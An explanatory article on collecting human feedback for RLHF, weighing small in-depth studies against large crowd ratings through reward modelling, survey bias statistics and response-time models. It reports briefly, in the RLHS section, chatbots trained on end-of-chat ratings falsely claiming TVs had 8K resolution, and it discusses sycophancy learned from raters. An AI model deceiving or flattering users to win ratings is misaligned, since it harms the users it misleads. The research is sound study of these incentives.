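# Small in-depth studies and large-scale ratings as sources of human feedback for AI alignment

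## How human feedback trains a model, and two ways to collect it

Human feedback is people's judgment of what a model produces, such as which of two answers is better, how good an answer is, or what is wrong with it. Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on these judgments because nobody has managed to write a formula for a good answer. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is one of the main tools of AI alignment, the work of getting AI systems to behave as people intend.

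Developers can collect human judgments in two ways. In an in-depth study, they bring a few dozen people into a supervised session and record in detail how each person judges. For at-scale feedback, they gather quick choices from thousands of people through online panels, hired raters or the product itself. The two kinds of data are prone to different errors, and developers have to decide how much of each to collect.

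### From a choice to a trained model

RLHF begins with a model that can already answer questions. A model fresh from pretraining, which teaches it to predict the next word of web text, does not do this reliably. If prompted for the capital of France, it might continue with the same question about Germany (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Developers therefore first fine-tune the model on examples of questions with good answers. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides the next stage, which uses people's preferences, into four steps. First, people rank possible outputs. The developer then combines the rankings where several people judged the same output, and trains a reward model on the result to score any output. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely.

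In a fictional example, a user pastes in a plan for a café and asks whether to quit a job for it. The rent in the plan is higher than the sales could ever cover. A candid response points this out and advises keeping the job for now, while a flattering response praises the concept and wishes the user luck.

A rater makes a pairwise comparison by reading two answers and picking the better one. Developers like comparisons because, as Lambert notes, people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The chosen answer may still be wrong, since the rater only judged it better than the other.

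The Bradley–Terry model connects picks to scores. It gives each response a score $r$ and turns the difference between two scores into a probability of choice:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Say the flattering answer scores 1.4 and the candid one 1.0. The difference is 0.4, $e^{-0.4}$ is about 0.67, and $1/(1 + 0.67)$ is about 0.60, so the formula predicts that the flattering answer gets 60 percent of the picks. A difference of zero would give 50 percent, and a difference of 2 about 88 percent. Only the difference matters, so scores of 101.4 and 101.0 would also give 60 percent.

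The scores come from the reward model, usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and a response. To train it, a developer feeds in pairs with the winner marked and adjusts the parameters to shrink the loss, which for each pair is $-\log P(\text{chosen beats rejected})$. Suppose 10,000 people judge the café pair and 6,000 pick the flattering answer. At a gap of 0.4, each flattering pick adds 0.51 to the loss and each candid pick adds 0.91. The total is lowest where the predicted probability equals the observed share, at a gap of ln(6,000/4,000), or 0.405, so the scores above are already about as good as this data allows. (A real reward model gets a few judgments each on tens of thousands of pairs, and has to generalise from whatever the winners have in common. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) counts 68 to 75 percent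 accuracy on new pairs as good, and treats higher figures as a frequent sign of overfitting to quirks of the raters.)

A gap of 0.4 is ambiguous, though. All 10,000 people might lean slightly towards flattery and pick it six times out of ten, or 6,000 might love it while 4,000 find it irresponsible. Both cases produce the same clicks and the same fitted scores.

In the last step the language model writes responses to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the parameters towards whatever scored well. Left alone, this process drifts into odd text that happens to score highly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and maximise

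$$\text{expected score} - \beta \times \mathrm{KL}(\text{new model} \parallel \text{starting model})$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the output probabilities have moved, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The exact solution multiplies each response's old probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. If the starting model wrote only the two café answers, equally often, then $\beta = 1$ would leave it flattering 60 percent of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$ the odds become $e^{4}$, about 55 to 1, and it flatters 98 percent of the time. Real training stops short of the exact solution, but a modest majority among raters can still turn into near-uniform behaviour in the model.

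Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same goal but uses no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It starts from that exact solution and solves it for the score, which is $\beta$ times the log of the new probability over the old one, plus a term that cancels in any comparison. Substituting this score into the Bradley–Terry loss lets developers train the language model directly on the pairs. Each step raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model. According to Lambert, comparisons of the two methods put DPO slightly behind reinforcement learning, but developers use it widely because it is much simpler. The choice of method matters little for data collection, since both use the same pairs. Standard DPO also gives every pair equal weight, however strong the rater's preference, unless the developer picks a variant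 that requires a larger score gap for stronger preferences.

### One question, asked twice

Researchers could ask people the café question (which of these two answers is better?) in two ways. They could have 60 people each spend an hour in a supervised session, or have 10,000 people each click once. The café, the results and the price of a session are all made up.

| | 60 people, one hour each | 10,000 people, one click each |
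|---|---|---|
| The record | The choice; its strength on a scale; response time and eye movements; reasons in the person's own words; the same choice again at the end of the hour; age, work, experience with chatbots | The choice; which answer stood on the left; the time of the click; sometimes a country |
| Picks for flattery | 24 of 60 (40 percent) | 6,000 of 10,000 (60 percent) |
| Cost per person | 150 dollars for pay, supervisor and room | 1 dollar |
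| Total | 9,000 dollars | 10,000 dollars |

Lambert reports that one human preference costs as little as a dollar in 2026, while a single prompt can cost more than ten. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives a price of two to five dollars per comparison, with three raters on each pair. Clicks from a product's own users cost almost nothing. Prices per click don't account for discarded data. Lambert describes a small contract with a data vendor as taking six weeks and costing about 500,000 dollars, and expects much of the early batches to be thrown away.

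The two versions gave different results, 40 percent against 60 percent, and neither record shows why. Maybe an hour was long enough for people to read the rent figure and see the problem, in which case the session measured a more considered judgment and the clicks measured a first impression. Or maybe people who can spare an hour on a weekday like bluntness more than most people do. Chance could also account for some of the difference, since only 60 people took part in the session.

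Even where the richer record is better, the standard pipeline makes little use of it. Lambert reports that some early RLHF projects asked raters to mark their preference on an eight-point scale, then reduced the answer to a binary choice for training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives a recipe that also discards pairs on which fewer than 70 percent of raters agree. With three raters, a two-to-one split is 67 percent, so only unanimous pairs are kept and the reward model gets no data on the disagreement. The café pair, which splits the population 60–40, would be kept 28 percent of the time, and in 77 percent of those cases the unanimous vote would be for flattery.

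Some newer work uses more detailed feedback. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which trains AI agents to handle personal information, annotators choose between two responses, give yes-or-no labels for whether each one leaks something sensitive or omits something the task needs, and write down their reasons. The paper tests two ways of using these annotations. The first gives an AI judge the annotations for a prompt when it scores new responses to that prompt. The second trains a reward model on all the annotations, so that it can score responses without being given any annotations.

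### Richness and representativeness

Signal richness is how much one observation reveals about what a person prefers, how strongly and why. Representativeness is how closely the people sampled resemble the target population (the people whose judgments the model is meant to reflect) in characteristics that affect their answers. Neither guarantees the other, because richness depends on what a study records and representativeness on whom it samples.

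Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, similarly distinguish the quality of feedback (its accuracy and reliability) from its representativeness. Quality in their sense differs slightly from richness, because a click can record a choice accurately and still leave out the reason for it. Their own analysis shows why the reason matters. They re-examined part of an older set of human comparisons from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and sorted the pairs on which annotators disagreed. Subjectivity accounted for 28 percent, different criteria for 29 percent, and different thresholds on the same criterion for 37 percent. Very little of the disagreement came from accidental clicks. One rater might pick the flattering café answer because encouragement matters most to them. Another might pick it because they want candour but find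 the candid answer too harsh. A developer would respond to those two people differently, but can't tell them apart from their clicks.

With a fixed budget, collecting richer feedback means hearing from fewer people, because it costs more per person. A group that makes up 5 percent of the population supplies about 500 of 10,000 randomly drawn people, but only about 3 of 60. Giving all 10,000 the full hour would cost 1.5 million dollars. The hour also limits who takes part, because people with small children, two jobs or a long journey tend not to come, and money only partly fixes this.

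Rich feedback and a representative sample conflict less than they seem to, however. Some richer feedback takes almost no extra effort to collect. Yeh and colleagues found pairs in which both answers were harmful or wrong, where raters had to pick more or less at random; a "both are bad" button would have fixed that. And a large sample is not automatically representative. Ten thousand clicks from an app's heaviest users can represent the general public less well than 60 people chosen at random. A thumbs-up button is neither rich nor representative, since it records one bit from whoever chooses to press it. *PrivacyAlign* has a rich record but a median of two raters per prompt, which is far too few to represent a population on any single question. A study with 1.5 million dollars could achieve both by selecting people at random, paying enough that most of them take part, and giving each a full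 session.

Whether a representative sample of raters is worth paying for depends on the raters' role. Coyne distinguishes three. Raters may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, in which case the best raters are those who most accurately predict what the designers would say. They may provide evidence, which calls for expertise if the question is factual and something like a poll if it is about what the community thinks. Or they may hold a kind of authority over the system, as a "mini-legislature", in which case choosing them randomly or representatively makes their verdict legitimate. For example, a company that has already decided its model must not flatter users doesn't need a cross-section of the public to enforce that decision, but it might want one to find out how much candour people will tolerate.

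### Where people still come in

AI models now do much of the judging that humans used to do. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern for RLHF in 2022, used a reward model trained on human comparisons for 33,000 prompts. Tülu 3, an open model released by the Allen Institute for AI in 2024, used about a million preference pairs judged by AI models. The shift is mostly due to price. Lambert estimates that a piece of AI feedback costs less than a cent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives a more cautious estimate, that AI feedback costs a tenth as much as human feedback and agrees with human raters 85 to 90 percent of the time.

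In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer, so reinforcement learning can reward correctness instead of relying on human preferences. In other areas, written documents replace some of the human feedback. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model judges which of two answers better follows a written principle, and its judgment replaces the human rater's. OpenAI and Anthropic now publish long descriptions of how their models should behave. More recently, developers have had AI models write a rubric, a checklist of criteria, for each prompt and grade answers against it.

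None of this settles the café question. No program can check the answer. A written specification can forbid flattery, but it will hardly determine how blunt to be with a nervous person who has already told their boss. An AI judge can evaluate the answer, but its standards come partly from earlier human comparisons.

Developers' disclosures suggest that people still do a fair amount of the work. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), post-training aims at the values in the company's written constitution, and crowd workers help with preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the same model lists preference data used during reinforcement learning. It adds that training may also use chats, when users press a feedback button or otherwise permit it, and data from employees' use of internal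 models. The summary gives no proportions, so the share from each source is unclear.

Lambert sees the rest of the human effort going into writing prompts, which determine what topics a model trains on, and into tasks at the edge of what models can do. Where people and AI judges share the labelling, he cites better results from sending the hard cases to people. *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) reuses existing comparisons, some made by people and some by models, by turning each into a checklist for rewarding a model's reasoning.

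People also check the AI judges. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), the majority of four AI judges preferred the newly trained model to its predecessor in 63 percent of blind comparisons and called 23 percent ties. The majority of human raters preferred the new model in 51 percent and called about 41 percent ties. The human raters were non-experts and the test was small, but the AI verdicts alone would have overstated how visible the improvement was to people.

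Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that raters' judgments become the "human preferences" a model trains on, but project managers and clients often choose which values the raters apply.

Lambert's rule of thumb for dividing the work between humans and AI is that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI data has low noise and high bias. That seems fair as a comparison, since an AI judge repeats the same tilt on every label, but it understates the bias in human data. In the chapter on preference data, Lambert warns of sycophancy and a taste for long answers, both of which can pass from raters into models. A larger sample averages out noise but not bias, so if another 10,000 people were asked the café question in the same way, about 6,000 of them would pick flattery again.

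## Choosing whose judgment to measure and adding up the errors

Whether those 6,000 picks for flattery are errors depends on whether the developer wanted people's first impressions or their considered views. Errors can only be measured against a target, so anyone planning to collect feedback first has to decide whose judgment to measure and which kind of judgment they want from those people.

### Whose judgment, and at what moment

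For the café question, the target population could be everyone who uses the chatbot, only those who ask it about money, or all adults in a country. These groups would probably give different percentages. A developer who doesn't choose one ends up measuring the judgment of whoever happened to answer.

The choice of whose judgment to measure affects recruitment, the wording of questions and the checks on quality. Coyne traces how the wording depends on whether raters extend the designers' judgment, provide evidence or hold authority. A rater asked "Which best fits company policy?" will try to answer as the designers would. A rater asked what most people would find offensive is reporting on the community, and one asked to decide whether the system should be able to produce an output at all is casting something like a vote. Designers can mark raters against their own answer key if the raters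 are standing in for them. An answer key makes no sense in a poll of the public, and agreement between raters is no sign of quality there either, because a good poll of a divided public should show the division. In that case, the developer would do better to train on the percentage than on the majority verdict.

People also judge the same answer differently at different times. The user with the café plan may enjoy the encouragement at first, notice the rent after thinking for ten minutes, and change their mind again a year later, when the café is either open or bankrupt.

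In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) show how much the timing of a rating can matter. They trained chatbots to advise shoppers who had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, but could not see the product details. A purchase that failed the requirement scored −1, no purchase scored 0, and a suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on the price. When the training used ratings from the end of the chat, satisfaction rose steadily while the shoppers' real score fell below zero. One model claimed 8K resolution for televisions that didn't have it. When raters saw a simulated outcome of the purchase before rating, satisfaction and the real score rose together. The results differed because a rating at the end of a chat depends on a guess about how things will turn out, which the chatbot can inflate. A language model played the shopper in the main experiments, so they are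 better evidence that this incentive exists than of its strength in people. However, a study with human participants also favoured the ratings made in hindsight.

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides a little evidence from ordinary use. Eight people used a browser extension that asked for a rating after a chat with an AI model, and again when it detected a related event, such as a booking confirmation after a chat about travel. Over two weeks it captured 182 conversations and 71 follow-ups. Participants mostly lowered their trust, and attributed this to having checked the answer rather than to the passing of time. Eight people are too few to establish how common this is (the p-value for trust was 0.045), but the change was in the same direction as in the shopping experiments.

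Later judgments have their own problems. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) uses the term "reflective endorsement" for the degree to which a person still supports a course of events when looking back on it, and points out that the result depends on when one asks. It also depends on luck. Someone who quit their job, opened the café and then got an unexpected rent cut might be grateful for the flattering answer, even though it was bad advice given the figures in the plan. Few developers can wait a year for a rating. For the café question, the most sensible target seems to be a considered view, meaning what a person would say after reading the plan and both answers with time to think.

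### Bias, variance and the café

Three kinds of error separate that target from the percentage a developer records. Sampling error comes from chance in who is picked, since a different 60 people would give a somewhat different result. Selection bias arises because people who answer differ from those who don't. Measurement error is the gap between the recorded answer and the judgment it was meant to capture, so it depends on the target. A hurried click accurately measures a first reaction but may be a poor measure of a considered view. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) lists several known biases of this kind, including a tendency to take assertive answers to be more factual than they are.

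Statisticians combine the errors by imagining that someone repeats the same collection many times. The bias is the gap between the average result and the truth. The variance is the average squared distance of the results from their own average. Each result misses the truth by the sum of these two gaps, and when one squares the sum, the cross term averages out to zero, which leaves

$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

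The square root of this is the typical error, in percentage points. Sampling error adds to the variance, selection bias adds to the bias, and measurement error can add to both. Even random misclicks bias the result of a two-way choice, because they pull it towards 50 percent. If the true figure is 60 percent and one person in five clicks at random, the result averages 58 percent.

Calculating the errors in the café example requires a known true value, so these invented numbers replace the earlier ones. The target population is everyone who uses the chatbot, and 60 percent of them prefer the candid answer on reflection. In 10,000 quick clicks from a crowd, 48 percent favor the candid answer. A lab runs careful sessions with 60 people from a narrow pool, those who live near a university and have a free hour on a weekday, and its results average 65 percent.

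| | Crowd | Lab |
|---|---|---|
| People | 10,000 | 60 |
| Average result for the candid answer | 48 percent | 65 percent |
| Bias | −12 points | +5 points |
| Sampling error (square root of the variance) | 0.5 points | 6.2 points |
| Typical error | √(12² + 0.5²), about 12 points | √(5² + 6.2²), about 8 points |

The lab is closer to the truth with far fewer people. Twenty sessions from its narrow pool would already be slightly more accurate than the crowd. With 600 people, the lab's typical error falls to 5.4 points, but it can't fall below 5 however many sessions the lab runs, because everyone comes from the same pool. The crowd reached its limit much earlier. Its typical error would have been 13.6 points with only 60 clicks, and the other 9,940 reduced that by only about a point and a half.

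The crowd also picks the wrong winner. A reward model fitted to its 48 percent would score the candid answer slightly below the flattering one, whereas a model fitted to the true preferences would score it clearly higher. The lab's bias happens to favor the right answer, so the lab would nearly always pick the right winner, but nobody could count on that in advance.

The crowd's data alone can't show where the 12 points come from. The 10,000 may be a perfect cross-section, with a fifth of those who would prefer candour on reflection clicking on flattery in a hurry. Or every click may be a considered view, and people who like flattery may be about 1.6 times as likely to answer. Either explanation would produce the same 48 percent, but slowing people down would fix the problem only in the first case.

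The crowd's sampling error of 0.5 points is a best case, since it assumes the clicks are independent. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) suggests, as a hypothesis to test, that shared working conditions may push many raters the same way at once. This is plausible but not established. If it gave any two raters' answers a correlation of just 0.01, 10,000 clicks would carry about as much information as 99 independent ones.

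### What a very small correlation does to a very large sample

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for the error of a sample average when people select themselves:

$$\text{sample average} - \text{population average} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma$$

Here $f$ is the share of the population that answers, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the population's opinions, which is at most 0.5 for a yes-or-no question. The important term is $\rho$, which Meng calls the data defect correlation. It is the correlation, across the whole population, between holding an opinion and answering the question.

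The formula follows from algebra and requires no assumption about randomness. The error of the sample average equals the covariance between answering and opinion, divided by $f$. A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of answering (a yes-or-no variable) is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$. Dividing this by $f$ gives the square root in the formula, $\sqrt{(1-f)/f}$. Meng does assume that people's recorded answers are accurate, so the formula covers selection and chance but not measurement error.

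Setting the squared error equal to that of a simple random sample gives the effective sample size, the number of randomly drawn people who would do equally well:

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{f}{1-f} \times \frac{1}{\rho^2}$$

Meng applies this to polls before the 2016 US presidential election. He guesses that the polls of the last few weeks together reached about 1 percent of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people. He uses a large online election survey to estimate that $\rho$ was about −0.005 for Trump voters, who were slightly less likely to report their choice. With $f$ = 0.01, even this small correlation reduces the effective sample size to (0.01/0.99)/0.000025, or about 400.

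If the electorate is evenly split and 0.95 percent of Trump voters answer, compared with 1.05 percent of other voters, Trump's share of the sample is 47.5 percent instead of 50. That 2.5-point error is the same size as the typical error in a random sample of 400 people. The usual formula, which uses only the number of answers, would give the 2.3 million answers a margin of error below 0.07 points.

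Random sampling avoids this because it keeps $\rho$ extremely small, typically around one over the square root of the population size, or about 0.00007 for 231 million eligible voters. When people decide for themselves whether to answer, nothing keeps $\rho$ that small. The size of the population then matters, contrary to what most introductory courses teach, because for a given $\rho$ and a given number of answers, a larger population means a smaller $f$ and a larger error.

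If the café chatbot has 10 million users (another invented number) and all of the crowd's bias comes from selection, a correlation of −0.008 is enough to produce that bias. The crowd's effective sample size is then about 17, compared with about 38 for the lab's 60 people.

Size does help when the data covers most of the population. Meng compares a 1 percent random survey, of whom 60 percent respond, with administrative records that cover 80 percent of the population. The records give the more accurate estimate unless their $\rho$ is more than about 26 times the survey's. At 50 percent coverage, the factor drops to 13. A company with ratings from four-fifths of its users could describe them well, but 10,000 clicks from a user base of 10 million cover only 0.1 percent of it.

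A developer can't estimate $\rho$ from the sample alone, because everyone in the sample answered. Meng could calculate it only because an election provided the true value. Reweighting the answers to match known features of the population can reduce $\rho$, but rarely to the level of a random sample.

### Three surveys of the same fact

The COVID-19 vaccination campaign offered another rare chance to compare surveys with the truth, since the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted the doses. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three online surveys that asked American adults about first doses between January and May 2021.

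| | Delphi–Facebook | Census Household Pulse | Axios–Ipsos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | About 250,000 a week | About 75,000 a wave | About 1,000 a wave |
| Recruitment | Invitations in Facebook's news feed | Texts and emails to households on the Census Bureau's address list | Panel recruited by post, with tablets and internet for those who had none |
| Weighting for education and race | No | Yes | Yes |
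| Overestimate in May 2021 | 17 points | 14 points | 4.2 points |

Harvard's *2 early vaccination surveys worse than worthless thanks to ‘big data paradox’* reports that the Facebook survey put the vaccination rate at 70 percent when the true rate was 53 percent. Bradley and colleagues estimated that survey's effective sample size in April at less than 10. The Axios–Ipsos survey's margins of error contained the CDC figure in 10 of 11 waves.

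Missing groups explain part of the gap. People with no more than a high school education make up 39 percent of American adults but were only 21 percent of the weighted Facebook sample, and they were less likely to have had the vaccine. Missing groups can't explain all of it, because Household Pulse weighted for education and race and was still off by more than ten points. Recruitment seems to have mattered more than weighting. When the researchers reweighted one Axios–Ipsos wave using only age and gender, it overestimated uptake by 2 points, compared with 11 for Facebook in the same period. But two of the three other small or medium-sized surveys they checked also missed the CDC figure, so a small sample doesn't guarantee accuracy.

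Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who designed the Facebook survey, replied to an early version of the paper in *Big data, big problems*. They accept that their survey overestimated vaccination, but say that they built it to detect changes and compare places. They calculate that a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to rank the states by vaccination rate on 27 March 2021 as well as the survey did. The early version had put the survey's effective sample size at 20, which is too few people to rank 50 states. Bradley and colleagues answer that the survey also got the trend wrong, because its error grew as the vaccination campaign went on. Reinhart and Tibshirani show that a fixed selection bias would produce this growing error while vaccination rates were rising.

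For AI feedback, their point about purpose holds only partly. Raters' consistent preference for flattery does little harm to a comparison of two models that flatter equally, but it ruins a comparison of a candid model with a flattering one, because the bias then distorts the difference the developer wants to measure.

Reinhart and Tibshirani also object that the formula leaves out measurement error. They imagine a perfect random sample of a population that is half vaccinated, and an interviewer so intimidating that everyone claims to have had the vaccine. The survey result would be 100 percent, and putting that error into Meng's formula would give a large $\rho$ even though there was no selection. Something milder may have happened in the real surveys. Axios–Ipsos asked whether people knew anyone who had received the vaccine, and "Yes, I have" was one possible answer. An unvaccinated person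 could truthfully say yes by naming a relative, and may have felt less pressure to lie. Reinhart and Tibshirani offer this as speculation, and nobody tested both wordings on the same group of people. Bradley and colleagues acknowledge that their calculated correlation includes measurement bias as well as selection, so the 17 points remain unexplained, as do the crowd's 12.

The statistician Andrew Gelman agreed with the paper's main message but questioned its claim that small biases are "compounded" as a sample grows. He pointed out that the two big surveys would have been just as biased if they had been smaller, so "persist" would be more accurate. Shiro Kuriwaki, a co-author, replied that Gelman was exactly right, and that by "compounded" they had meant that bias becomes a larger part of the total error. Meng added that the paradox lies in people's intuitions, since the error bars shrink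 while the bias does not.

The café crowd fits both descriptions. Bias makes up 78 percent of the mean squared error with 60 clicks and 99.8 percent with 10,000, but the bias stays at 12 points and the typical error falls slightly. Gelman's wording is the better guide for a planner, because the extra clicks make the estimate easier to believe without making it worse. The usual 95 percent interval around the lab's result is so wide that it would still contain the truth about 88 percent of the time. The crowd's interval, 48 percent plus or minus one point, would practically never contain it.

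### The case against using observed judgments

All of this assumes that people's judgments are worth measuring. In *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should avoid training models on observed human behaviour wherever they can. They base this partly on the errors listed above, and add that once a model has learned these errors, nobody can separate them from the rest of what it has learned.

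They also argue that even a perfect measurement of people's judgments would include their mistakes. Most people accept that if they prefer A to B and B to C, they should prefer A to C. But they often break this rule when they have many options, and a model that imitates their choices will break it too. People's judgments also change in response to the models. People who have used a flattering assistant for a year may come to expect flattery, so training a model can change the judgments it is meant to match.

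Rodemann and colleagues would rather have developers write down principles and train models to follow them, and use observed judgments, if at all, only to correct a finished model after someone has inspected its workings. They support this with a comparison of two methods for choosing each next word in a language model's output. One method scored higher on resemblance to human-written text (87 against 83), but the other scored higher on a formula that rewards coherence and variety (90 against 82), and human evaluators preferred it for coherence 66 percent of the time. This support is weaker than it looks, because resemblance to human writing is different from human preference, and the experiment relies on people's judgments to decide which method is better.

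The proposal has a similar difficulty. Rodemann and colleagues say that principles of rational choice can win broad social consensus, but whether a principle has that consensus is a question about what people think. The principles nearly everyone agrees on also tend to give little guidance. Consistency between A, B and C, for example, does not determine how blunt to be about a café. They concede that statistics can remedy many of the biases if researchers state their assumptions, and that training on human judgments has made small models perform well. They end by recommending a middle ground.

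Other critics think that preferences are the wrong target even when measured accurately. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) objects that a preference records only the end result of a person's reasoning. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) proposes that an AI system should instead meet standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate those standards. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) applies this idea to existing data, arguing that a rater who compares two answers is mostly judging whether each is good of its kind, and only loosely reporting a personal wish. That seems right for the café, since a person can enjoy flattery and still believe that an adviser ought to mention the rent. This is a good reason to change the question raters see, perhaps to "Which answer would a good adviser give?",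 and to record their reasons. Measurement is still necessary, because finding out which standards people accept requires asking a sample of them.

A more basic doubt is whether raters have any view to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on the political scientist Philip Converse's finding from the 1960s that on some political questions, people asked again months later gave close to random replies. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes, and combining more of them yields no information about what people value. Ghafouri and colleagues still expect human feedback to work where raters understand the criterion in the same way, hold a stable view and can express it through the interface. They think many comparisons between a clearly better and a clearly worse answer qualify. The café pair probably qualifies in part, because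 the rent is a plain fact, but many raters will never have had to decide how gently to break the news.

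## Recording response times and eye movements in small studies

Someone with firm views on candour will probably choose between the two café answers quickly, while someone who has never thought about it may go back and forth for a minute. Their clicks alone don't show this difference. In a supervised session, researchers can also record how long each person took and where they looked, which gives some indication of how strong and settled the preference was.

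Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* that asking people how strongly they feel, with ratings or slider bars, complicates the screen and demands effort, whereas timing their choices adds no work for them. They give the example of an online shop that offers one product at a time. Customers skip nearly everything, so their choices reveal little about which products they mildly dislike and which they can't stand. Response times reveal the difference if customers are quicker to skip the products they can't stand.

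### The drift-diffusion model

Psychologists often describe the link between speed and preference with the drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as a running tally of evidence. For a person choosing between answers A and B, it works like this:

1. The person takes in the question and both answers. This takes a fixed amount of time, the non-decision time.
2. A tally of evidence starts at zero and wanders up and down at random. It also has a steady tendency in one direction, the drift, which equals the person's score for A minus their score for B.
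3. If the tally reaches an upper barrier at $+a$ first, the person picks A. If it reaches a lower barrier at $-a$ first, they pick B. The time since the tally started is the decision time.

After time $t$ the tally stands at $vt + B(t)$, where $v$ is the drift and $B(t)$ is Brownian motion, a random movement whose variance grows by one in each unit of time. A high barrier describes a cautious person, who decides slowly but consistently. Two formulas follow:

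$$P(\text{picks A}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2av}} \qquad\qquad \text{expected decision time} = \frac{a}{v}\tanh(av)$$

The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 in an S-shape, and at zero drift the expected time is $a^2$. The formula for choices is the Bradley–Terry model with the score difference multiplied by $2a$. The drift-diffusion model therefore predicts choices in the same way as standard reward modelling, but it also predicts response times.

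With the barrier at 1, the formulas give these values:

| Drift | Probability of picking A | Expected decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.599 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.982 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.33 |

Between drift 2 and drift 3, the probability rises only from 0.982 to 0.998, while the expected time falls by almost a third. In a session with 60 people, a drift of 2 produces about one dissenting pick on average and a drift of 3 usually produces none. But a drift of 2 also produces none about a third of the time, so it is hard to tell the two apart from the choices alone. The average of the 60 decision times separates them more clearly, at about 0.48 ± 0.04 for drift 2 and 0.33 ± 0.02 for drift 3. For weak preferences, nearly all the information is in the choices, because going from drift 0 to drift 0.2 barely changes the time.

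Researchers can recover the drift by dividing the average choice by the average time. To see why, count each pick of A as +1 and each pick of B as −1. At the moment of decision the tally stands at either $+a$ or $-a$, so its average is $a$ times the average choice. The random movement averages out to zero, so the average tally also equals the drift times the average time. Setting the two equal gives

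$$\frac{v}{a} = \frac{\text{average choice}}{\text{average decision time}}$$

At drift 2 the average choice is 0.982 − 0.018 = 0.964, and 0.964 divided by 0.482 is 2. The unknown barrier only rescales one person's scores, so it doesn't affect which answer that person ranks higher.

Decision times could in principle settle the ambiguity in the original café example, where 6,000 of 10,000 people picked flattery. If everyone leans slightly towards flattery, with a drift of 0.2, the average decision takes 0.99 time units. If the crowd is divided, with a drift of 2 towards flattery for 6,000 people and towards candour for the other 4,000, the average is 0.48.

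### From the ratio to a reward model

Li and colleagues tested the ratio in a program that has a fixed amount of a person's time to find the option they like best. The program shows pairs of options, drops those with the lowest estimated scores, and repeats until one is left. It treats each score as a weighted sum of the option's features, so responses to different pairs all help to estimate the same weights. The researchers took three existing data sets of human choices and response times, fitted a drift-diffusion model to each participant, and used the fitted models to simulate responses to the pairs. In all three data sets, the program recommended the wrong option less often when it used response times as well as choices. Showing mostly close pairs, where choices are most informative, did worse. Close pairs take longer to answer, and the program can only estimate which pairs are close.

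The participants in those data sets were real, but Li and colleagues simulated the answers in the test using the same model that the estimator assumes. They therefore showed only that the ratio helps if people behave like the model.

The ratio also needs averages, and a typical RLHF data set has only one or a few answers to each pair. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, therefore train a model to predict the average time for any pair. Putting its predictions straight into the ratio would be risky, because a time that is 10 percent too low makes the preference look 11 percent too strong. Their loss function removes most of this error. With the barrier at 1, the loss for each answer is

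$$\big(c - (t-\hat t)\,\tilde r - r\,\hat t\,\big)^2$$

where $c$ is the choice (+1 or −1), $t$ the recorded decision time, $\hat t$ the predicted average time, $\tilde r$ a rough first estimate of the score difference, and $r$ the final estimate. If the predicted time is too low, recorded times exceed it on average, and the middle term subtracts roughly what the mistake would have added. What remains is about the product of the two errors. With both the predicted time and the rough estimate 10 percent too low, the final estimate is only about 1 percent off.

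Sawarni and colleagues prove that when scores are a weighted sum of features, the error of an estimate based only on choices grows exponentially with the size of the score differences, while the error of their estimate, which also uses response times, grows far more slowly. Their largest experiment used Pick-a-Pic, a public data set of about 500,000 AI-generated images. They took the "true" preferences from an existing scoring model and simulated both the choices and the response times with a drift-diffusion model. Reward models trained with the new loss came closer to the true scores than models trained on choices alone. The method assumes that all raters share the same scores, which is false for the café.

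### Raters who differ

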